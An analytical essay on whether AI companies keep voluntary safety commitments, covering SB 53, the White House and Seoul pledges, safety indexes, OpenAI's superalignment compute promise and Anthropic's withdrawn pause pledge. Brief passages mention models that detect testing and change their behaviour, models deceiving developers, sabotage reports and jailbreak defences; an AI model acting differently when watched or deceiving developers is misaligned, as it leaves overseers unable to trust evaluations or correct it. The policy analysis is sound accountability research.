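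The study does not prove that the programme made firms worse, because firms chose whether to join the association and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Emissions also measure only part of safety. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect if only outside law can bind a company, since a firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to follow its codes.

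In their 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when self-regulation works. Plants that had committed to police their own compliance were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, which supports the case for law. But they were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. That fits the laboratory evidence that people can respond badly to control. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their word, as Karnofsky would expect. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

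The Bangladesh Accord shows that companies can create an outside enforcer by contract. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 clothing brands eventually signed the Accord, an agreement with international trade unions. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings, and the brands had to make sure factories could afford repairs. If a brand failed to do its part, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

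The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands. Both settled, one for $2.3 million. By 2018 the factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Arbitration may not explain all of this progress, because a rival group of mostly North American brands, whose agreement gave unions no such power, reported similarly high repair rates, and both groups were working under intense public attention.

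Unions could start a case under the Accord, while SB 53 leaves that to California's attorney general. The unions had a strong reason to act because they represented the workers who could die in an unsafe factory. The attorney general has many other duties and a limited budget. The Accord also covered hazards that an engineer could see, such as a missing fire door, and AI companies' promises are rarely so easy to check.

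Medical regulation is a closer match in this respect, since its reviewers already judge software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's test of accountability and gives the top rating to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices. Developers must submit evidence before they sell a device, committees can question them, and the agency can recall the device later. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices by early 2025. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and most of these devices do a single narrow job that reviewers can still assess. Rost warns that the most capable general models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a regulator with every legal power might still be misled about what a model does.

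### Small fines and slow laws

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the companies the law covers. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. In the earlier example of a firm that would gain $300 million by breaking its promise, the fine would add less than $1 million to the expected cost. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would come to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, enough to outweigh that gain if detection were likely. A ruling against a company could still drive away customers and staff, so SB 53's effect probably depends more on publicity than on the fine.

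Legislation is also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act does not take effect until January 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models more than five years later.

California's AI law, SB 53, needed changes within eight months of taking effect. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed an earlier bill and did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. When it asked for the change, only days remained in the legislative session.

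The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that letting companies write their own standards by law has an advantage, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define good ones. Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write technical standards but argues that companies are not the only alternative. In US accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Such a body could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, without letting companies revise them.

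State laws are also vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, the order cannot pre-empt state laws as an act of Congress can. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws but, as Gallagher points out, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. States kept regulating, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Congress was still deadlocked in August.

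Trump also met the leaders of the largest AI companies in the week of California's subpoena. They signed a voluntary joint commitment to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. New York was still preparing to enforce its act in November, so state law remained the main source of binding duties in the United States, but a single act of Congress could remove those duties. An outsider who relies on a legal duty therefore also has to consider who can amend the law.

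### When a government wants fewer restraints

The case for outside law usually assumes that the state wants companies to be more careful, but in early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to be less restrictive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then classified the company as a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that some observers saw the classification as political retaliation and as possibly unconstitutional.

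In this dispute, the federal government made it expensive for the company to keep the limits it had set for itself. A government is a large customer as well as a lawmaker, so it can punish a company for keeping a promise as well as for breaking one. SB 53 would have given Anthropic little help, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Even if a company wrote limits on military use into its framework, a federal contract might prevent California from enforcing them.

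The dispute also complicates the other views. It suggests that a company's leaders can keep to a limit that hurts the company, even under pressure, as people who trust in character would hope. But Just Security also reports that the US military had already used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Those uses may not have crossed either of Anthropic's limits, but an outsider who had heard only about the limits could still have misjudged what the company allowed.

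The White House has also pressed Anthropic to be more cautious. It asked the company not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It apparently feared that the wrong people would gain those abilities and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no published threshold for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The request may have been sensible, but outsiders could not have predicted it and cannot count on another like it.

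Hobbes's point also applies to officials, since an official who acts without a rule is bound only to himself. These episodes therefore do more to weaken the case for trusting governments than the case for law. A statute with written thresholds and a right of appeal would restrain the officials as well as the company.

### An independent public-interest layer

Just Security's article proposes a third source of accountability, independent of both companies and governments. It would include oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and user councils. The article's author, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, offers that board as an imperfect model. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

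The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta. For example, when Meta took down an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities, the board overturned the decision. The board's wider recommendations do not bind Meta, though a committee tracks and publishes what Meta does about them. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board, which the author considers a vulnerability. An AI version would draw on an industry-wide fund, choose its members independently of the companies, and have the power to act before harm occurs.

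Meta's record with the board is weak evidence of whether an AI company would obey such a body when the stakes were high. Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a major model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The board's authority also came from Meta's decision to create it, so Hobbes's problem still applies unless a contract or statute prevents the company from withdrawing. Independent bodies would be more useful to outsiders if the law gave them access to the companies' evidence and the right to bring a case. The Bangladesh Accord gave its unions such a right by letting them take brands to arbitration.

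## How often stated commitments have been kept

The new AI laws are too recent to have much of a record, but AI companies have been making promises to governments since 2023, with no penalty for breaking them. Several groups have tried to score how well the companies kept these promises.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

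In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The commitments set no standard for success, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original wording. For the commitment to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it limits access to staff who need it, and whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats.

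A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had taken the action in question. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 52% according to Wang and colleagues' published abstract, and 53% in their detailed results. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied widely:

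| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
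| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates compliance because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The abstract and the detailed results differ on the worst result, which was for protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The detailed results give Palantir, one of those 11, full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

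The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's ordinary business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The July group consists of these six members and Inflection, which scored 37%. Being a large developer with staff to write safety documents may therefore have mattered more than signing early.

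Across the 30 questions, companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models can do, and all 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, through a single government consortium. Only five published safety evaluations. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

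### What a company's silence means

The study's main limitation is that it scores only public disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as one that left them unprotected. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word.

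Companies can most easily defend secrecy about security, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company earned the point on each of the three security questions, so some disclosure must be possible. Some of the companies that scored zero also develop few models and may have had little to protect.

The commitment on public reporting avoids part of this problem, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to report. Companies averaged 64% on this commitment, and the researchers found no published safety evaluations from 11 of the 16 companies. However, some companies may have had nothing to report, because the first signatories' commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the later signatories' commitments applied only to models more powerful than their own best one.

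A little evidence also comes from asking companies directly. MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories in 2024, and six replied. Its reporter found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree, which suggests that gaps in disclosure do not explain the whole pattern.

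In other ways, the scoring was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies could also earn points for things they would have done anyway. OpenAI's 83% is therefore best read as the share of questions on which the company could point to a supporting document, and it shows little about how much the promises changed the company's conduct.

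### A promise with a deadline

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made an easier-to-check promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

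Ten of the 16 published a framework around the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, includes all ten. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework that covered only AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

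Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. Of these, 11 had published a framework, and Nvidia later became the twelfth. METR's count was still twelve in December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, applied a stricter test. It tracked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. Ten of the original 16 had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

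The tracker's most consistent finding was that thresholds were vague and incomplete, even at OpenAI and Microsoft. It did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. So the better frameworks identify specific dangers but don't make clear what level of danger would stop a release.

Some frameworks also included conditions that could excuse a company from following them. Meta promised certain security protections only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A company can publish such a framework on time and still be largely free to act as it chooses.

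### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the July edition. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

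Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company did better than that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven of the nine companies had also made promises at the White House or in Seoul:

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Framework promised in Seoul | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
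| Google | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |

The same companies do well each time, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. All these projects rely heavily on documents the companies publish, so a company that writes a lot will tend to do well on all of them. xAI is the exception. It published a framework, but reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

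The index's reviewers judge companies against their own idea of good practice, so a bad grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promises. Some indicators have little to do with keeping commitments, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey, or whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be a fair complaint about parts of the index, but it does not explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta had released its models in the same way and still wrote one.

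The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. It based this mainly on comparing reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. The institute cannot verify most of what companies report about themselves, so its evidence is stronger on public behaviour, such as lobbying, than on what happens inside the companies.

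### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI at least partly broke a promise that had looked more precise than most. In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

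The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise contained a number and a period, but it was less specific than it seemed. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its capacity then doubled every year. The promise could mean any of these:

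- 20 units in total, spread over four years
- a fifth of the original chips for all four years, or 80 units
- a fifth of everything OpenAI had during the four years, or 300 units

The words "secured to date" seem to rule out the last of these. Yet in the summer of 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. His version increased the total but also widened the range of work that could count towards it. OpenAI could then include computing power spent on making its commercial products safe, which it would have needed anyway.

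OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team received, so a breach was hard to see. Outsiders found out from former staff who talked to journalists. At the time, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, so some who wanted to talk may have stayed silent. OpenAI dropped that threat in May 2024 after it became public.

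There was no independent checker either. The executives who allocated the chips were also the ones who could say whether the team had received its share. Breaking the promise carried no penalty, and any chips they withheld from the team were immediately available for products. OpenAI did eventually lose two prominent researchers and attract a good deal of bad publicity as a result, but by then the announcement had already helped it recruit. Altman was also able to restate the promise without anyone's consent.

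OpenAI may still keep the narrowest version of this promise, perhaps without trying, because the four years end in July 2027 and a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023 is probably tiny compared with what it has now. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke the promise, as the team itself seems to have understood it, within a year. The promise failed all five conditions, but the most damaging failure was the lack of an agreed way to measure the 20%, without which even a diligent auditor could not have clearly determined whether OpenAI kept it.

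### Broken promises or vague ones?

This record could mean that companies break promises when keeping them is inconvenient, or that most of the promises were too vague to keep or break.

There is good evidence that the White House commitments were vague. The two researchers who scored them agreed on only 76% of their yes-or-no answers, when guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreement. Companies also interpreted the commitments in their own ways. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

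OpenAI got full marks for the same promise, partly because of an agreement with a US government institute. Yet in 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. This was consistent with the promise, in which the companies committed only to "work toward information sharing".

But vagueness probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because companies did worse on some clear promises than on some vague ones. They averaged 34% on the promise to pay outsiders who find flaws, which is fairly concrete. They also have good reason to advertise such a scheme, since it works only if people know about it. They averaged 55% on the much vaguer promise to empower safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers gave companies credit for any constructive step, so vague wording probably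 raised scores more often than it lowered them.

The Seoul deadline makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because nobody could misunderstand a promise to publish a document by a certain date. IBM, Samsung and Inflection might argue that they were not building the most advanced models, but Mistral and Z.ai can hardly say that, and they broke the promise. But most of the signatories did publish, even though they faced no penalty for failing to, which is better than a thorough cynic would expect.

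The companies mostly left out the information that could hurt their business. They published frameworks without clear thresholds, and they described their models' abilities much more often than they reported the results of safety tests. A self-interested company that writes its own promises would do the same. It would be precise where that was unlikely to hurt its business, and vague where a precise promise might one day stop a profitable release, so that it could go ahead without breaking its word.

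That may not be deliberate. Governments helped shape the White House and Seoul commitments, and in 2023 nobody knew how to measure many of these risks. But the excuse gets weaker with time, and reviewers for the 2026 index still found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds.

The best test would be a promise that is clear, expensive to keep and already due. Promises to pause development at a dangerous threshold came closest. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A tally of kept and broken promises misses this kind of failure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

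## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. In it, the company pledged to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. This pledge became the best-known promise of its kind, but Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. Less than nine months later, the company announced that it had met a threshold much like one the pledge had covered. People who want binding structures, people who judge a company by its leaders and people who want laws can all find support in this case.

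### The pledge and its exceptions

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered scale loosely based on the one laboratories use for dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed a higher level. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", where scaling means training larger and more capable models. Under a later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had passed a danger threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking whether the model needed stronger ones.

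Anthropic could avoid pausing if its board revised the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or if it invoked the policy's exception for reckless competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The policy's second version, published in October 2024, let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did lower them, it would have to press the US government to act.

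Anthropic also made smaller changes, which it lists with its reasons in a public log. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the deadline from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 protections into effect, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. Both arguments are reasonable, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement at about the time it became hard to meet.

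Employees often described the policy as much firmer than these clauses suggest. When a LessWrong commenter complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled employees also saying that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He was replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post about the change.

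### What version 3 removed and added

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the pledge to pause and the higher safety levels planned for future models, although Anthropic kept the protections it already had. Anthropic had been expected to guard its most capable models against theft by hostile states, but this became a recommendation for the whole industry. In the current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

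Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay early if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay development if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is safe and its own safeguards are worse. If only one competitor has adopted a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard at a similar cost, but will not necessarily delay development.

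The policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers of the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. The policy introduced a public Frontier Safety Roadmap as well, a list of goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments".

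Anthropic also said it would work towards having outside experts review its Risk Reports and publish their views. Version 3 required a review only if a report both covered a model past the threshold for automated AI research and had so much removed from its public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever the Trust asks for one.

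### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

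This may be a good reason not to pause alone, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the change mainly corrected design flaws, and he did not claim that the company had only just noticed its competitors. He said he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard people would find it to accept revisions.

The original idea was that a company might reach a threshold, find that others were racing ahead, and tell the world that AI had become dangerous. One flaw was the assumption that the company would have convincing evidence. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models would be of little help in making biological weapons. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects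 companies to spend a long time unable to show that the risk is either low or high, and thinks that one that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Another flaw, and the one that had troubled Karnofsky most, was that Anthropic's staff were under pressure to find that no model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have meant a pause. This pressure can affect the results even if nobody lies. Suppose the tests leave researchers 50% sure that a model has crossed a threshold, and saying so would stop development for two years. A false alarm would lose the company those two years, while a missed crossing might go unnoticed for a long time. Conscientious researchers might well keep asking for more tests.

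Two decisions fit this account. In May 2025, Anthropic responded to uncertainty by adopting the required safeguards, which were within reach. On 10 February 2026, it ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, although it said that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold and the obligation. These are only two cases, and the February ruling may have been correct.

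Even if Karnofsky is right about the incentive, Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let somebody else decide when a model crosses a threshold, so that pressure on its own staff mattered less. Karnofsky answers that few organisations have the expertise and independence to review such decisions, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage. That is a fair reason to introduce outside review gradually, but a weaker reason to remove the penalty before that review is in place.

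### What the pledge did inside the company

Karnofsky's evidence that the old policy worked is more persuasive because he wanted to replace it. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous material, largely because the policy required strong defences. Other teams had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and get partner companies to use them. The official responsible for the policy met regularly with these teams. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the defences would have been weak.

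He was unsure, however, that the result justified the effort, and Habryka doubted it. Habryka estimated that anyone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of work, which would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question, so his estimate is not strong evidence either. The classifiers show that a written policy can make a company coordinate work it would otherwise neglect, whether or not that work was the best choice.

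The security work was more confused. The policy led to a large effort to protect model weights and a bigger security team, but staff disagreed about the goal. Some thought the company had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind. He thought Anthropic could probably have met that standard without some of its most demanding new controls.

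Preparations for the next level, ASL-4, went worse. Most people took it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause that might last for years. As he saw it, staff could either try unlikely solutions that would probably waste their effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far off. The urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared, and the ASL-4 requirement influenced daily work less than the earlier one, which had been difficult but achievable.

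### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise", while accepting that the text had always allowed revisions. Habryka's complaint was that people who predicted a revision were often dismissed or insulted. Habryka had also told employees for years that no AI company could keep out state-backed hackers, and thought Anthropic would eventually have to ruin itself or change the policy. On this view, Anthropic was right to drop the pledge and should never have made it.

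Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a similar position. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his analysis of the new text, he wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before the pledge fell due, but argued that a company that breaks its word, even for good reasons, has to accept that people will trust it less.

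Karnofsky accepted part of this. He agreed that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was giving up its ability to change course later, and that the company was responsible for this. But he wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, and not treat it as dishonourable just because it loosened a rule. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who had defended its leaders' sincerity on LessWrong, went further. He said that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault.

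Anthropic probably did not break the written rules of its old policy. It relied entirely on its right to revise the policy and did not use the exception for competitors. The company says in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

The critics have a stronger case about what employees said. On Hawley's account of trust, a colleague who knows you are counting on his lunch owes you something that a merely predictable colleague does not. Anthropic's staff knew people were counting on the pledge, and encouraged them to. Thomas said the pledge had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. By the time Anthropic withdrew it, those recruits had already given the company what it wanted from them. This is the problem of time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

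Outsiders would also find it hard to judge revisions on their merits, as Karnofsky asks. They relied on the pledge because they expected to have trouble judging for themselves whether Anthropic's later decisions were good or self-serving.

### The old and new policies under the five conditions

The rewrite made Anthropic's promises weaker in some ways and stronger in others:

| Condition | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
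|---|---|---|
| Specific | Clear that missing safeguards meant a pause; vague about the safeguards for the most capable models | Clear about which documents to publish and when; vague about what would stop a release |
| Breach visible | Poor, because Anthropic judged whether a model had crossed a threshold | Good for a missing report, poor for bad judgement inside one |
| Independent checker | A yearly outside review of procedure only | The same, plus outside review of some Risk Reports |
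| Breach costly | No formal penalty, but an obvious embarrassment | No formal penalty, and missing a Roadmap goal costs little |
| Hard to rewrite | Board approval after consulting the Trust | The same |

Independent checking has improved, especially because the Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The new policy also makes it easier to see whether Anthropic has done what it said. By October, the company had reported meeting three Roadmap goals. One was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic itself compared the system with the outsiders, and another of the three goals was only to launch some research projects.

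But the new commitments mostly concern what Anthropic will write and study. The company has made no public, unconditional promise to stop at any particular danger. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a pledge that the company would not follow. They still wanted more firm promises, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before Anthropic releases its most capable models.

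The weakest condition did not change. Karnofsky disputed the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, noting that he had begun pushing for this revision in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. The obstacles were real, but they were all inside the company. None of the people who had relied on the pledge had a vote, and the Trust had only a right to be consulted. Later changes came quickly, with four more editions between April and July 2026.

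Two of those editions changed the definition of the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic set it at double the normal rate of progress, or two years' worth of improvement in one. If more computing power and better methods would ordinarily make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) that year. In the April edition, Anthropic explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In the July edition, it ruled out cases in which AI had greatly sped up research but overall progress was steady or slowing because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic said that it wanted to capture the start of runaway acceleration and had found this hard to define. Both changes are defensible, but they made the threshold harder to meet only months before Anthropic had to decide whether it had been met.

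### The threshold announcement

Anthropic met the threshold anyway, and announced this in a filing to US regulators for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic revised the filing twice in about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

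The policy allows this, since the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including forecasts makes sense for a warning sign, because measurements of progress always lag behind the research that produced it. However, outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. He also found no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed the news in the document where a misleading statement could bring the heaviest legal penalties, which supports the view that companies disclose information under law that they would not disclose under voluntary policies.

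The announcement also fits Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more candid once candour no longer triggers a pause. It does not prove the claim, since Anthropic may have had stronger evidence by then. Some doubt about Anthropic's judgement also remained after the penalty was removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models had already crossed the line by 15 July.

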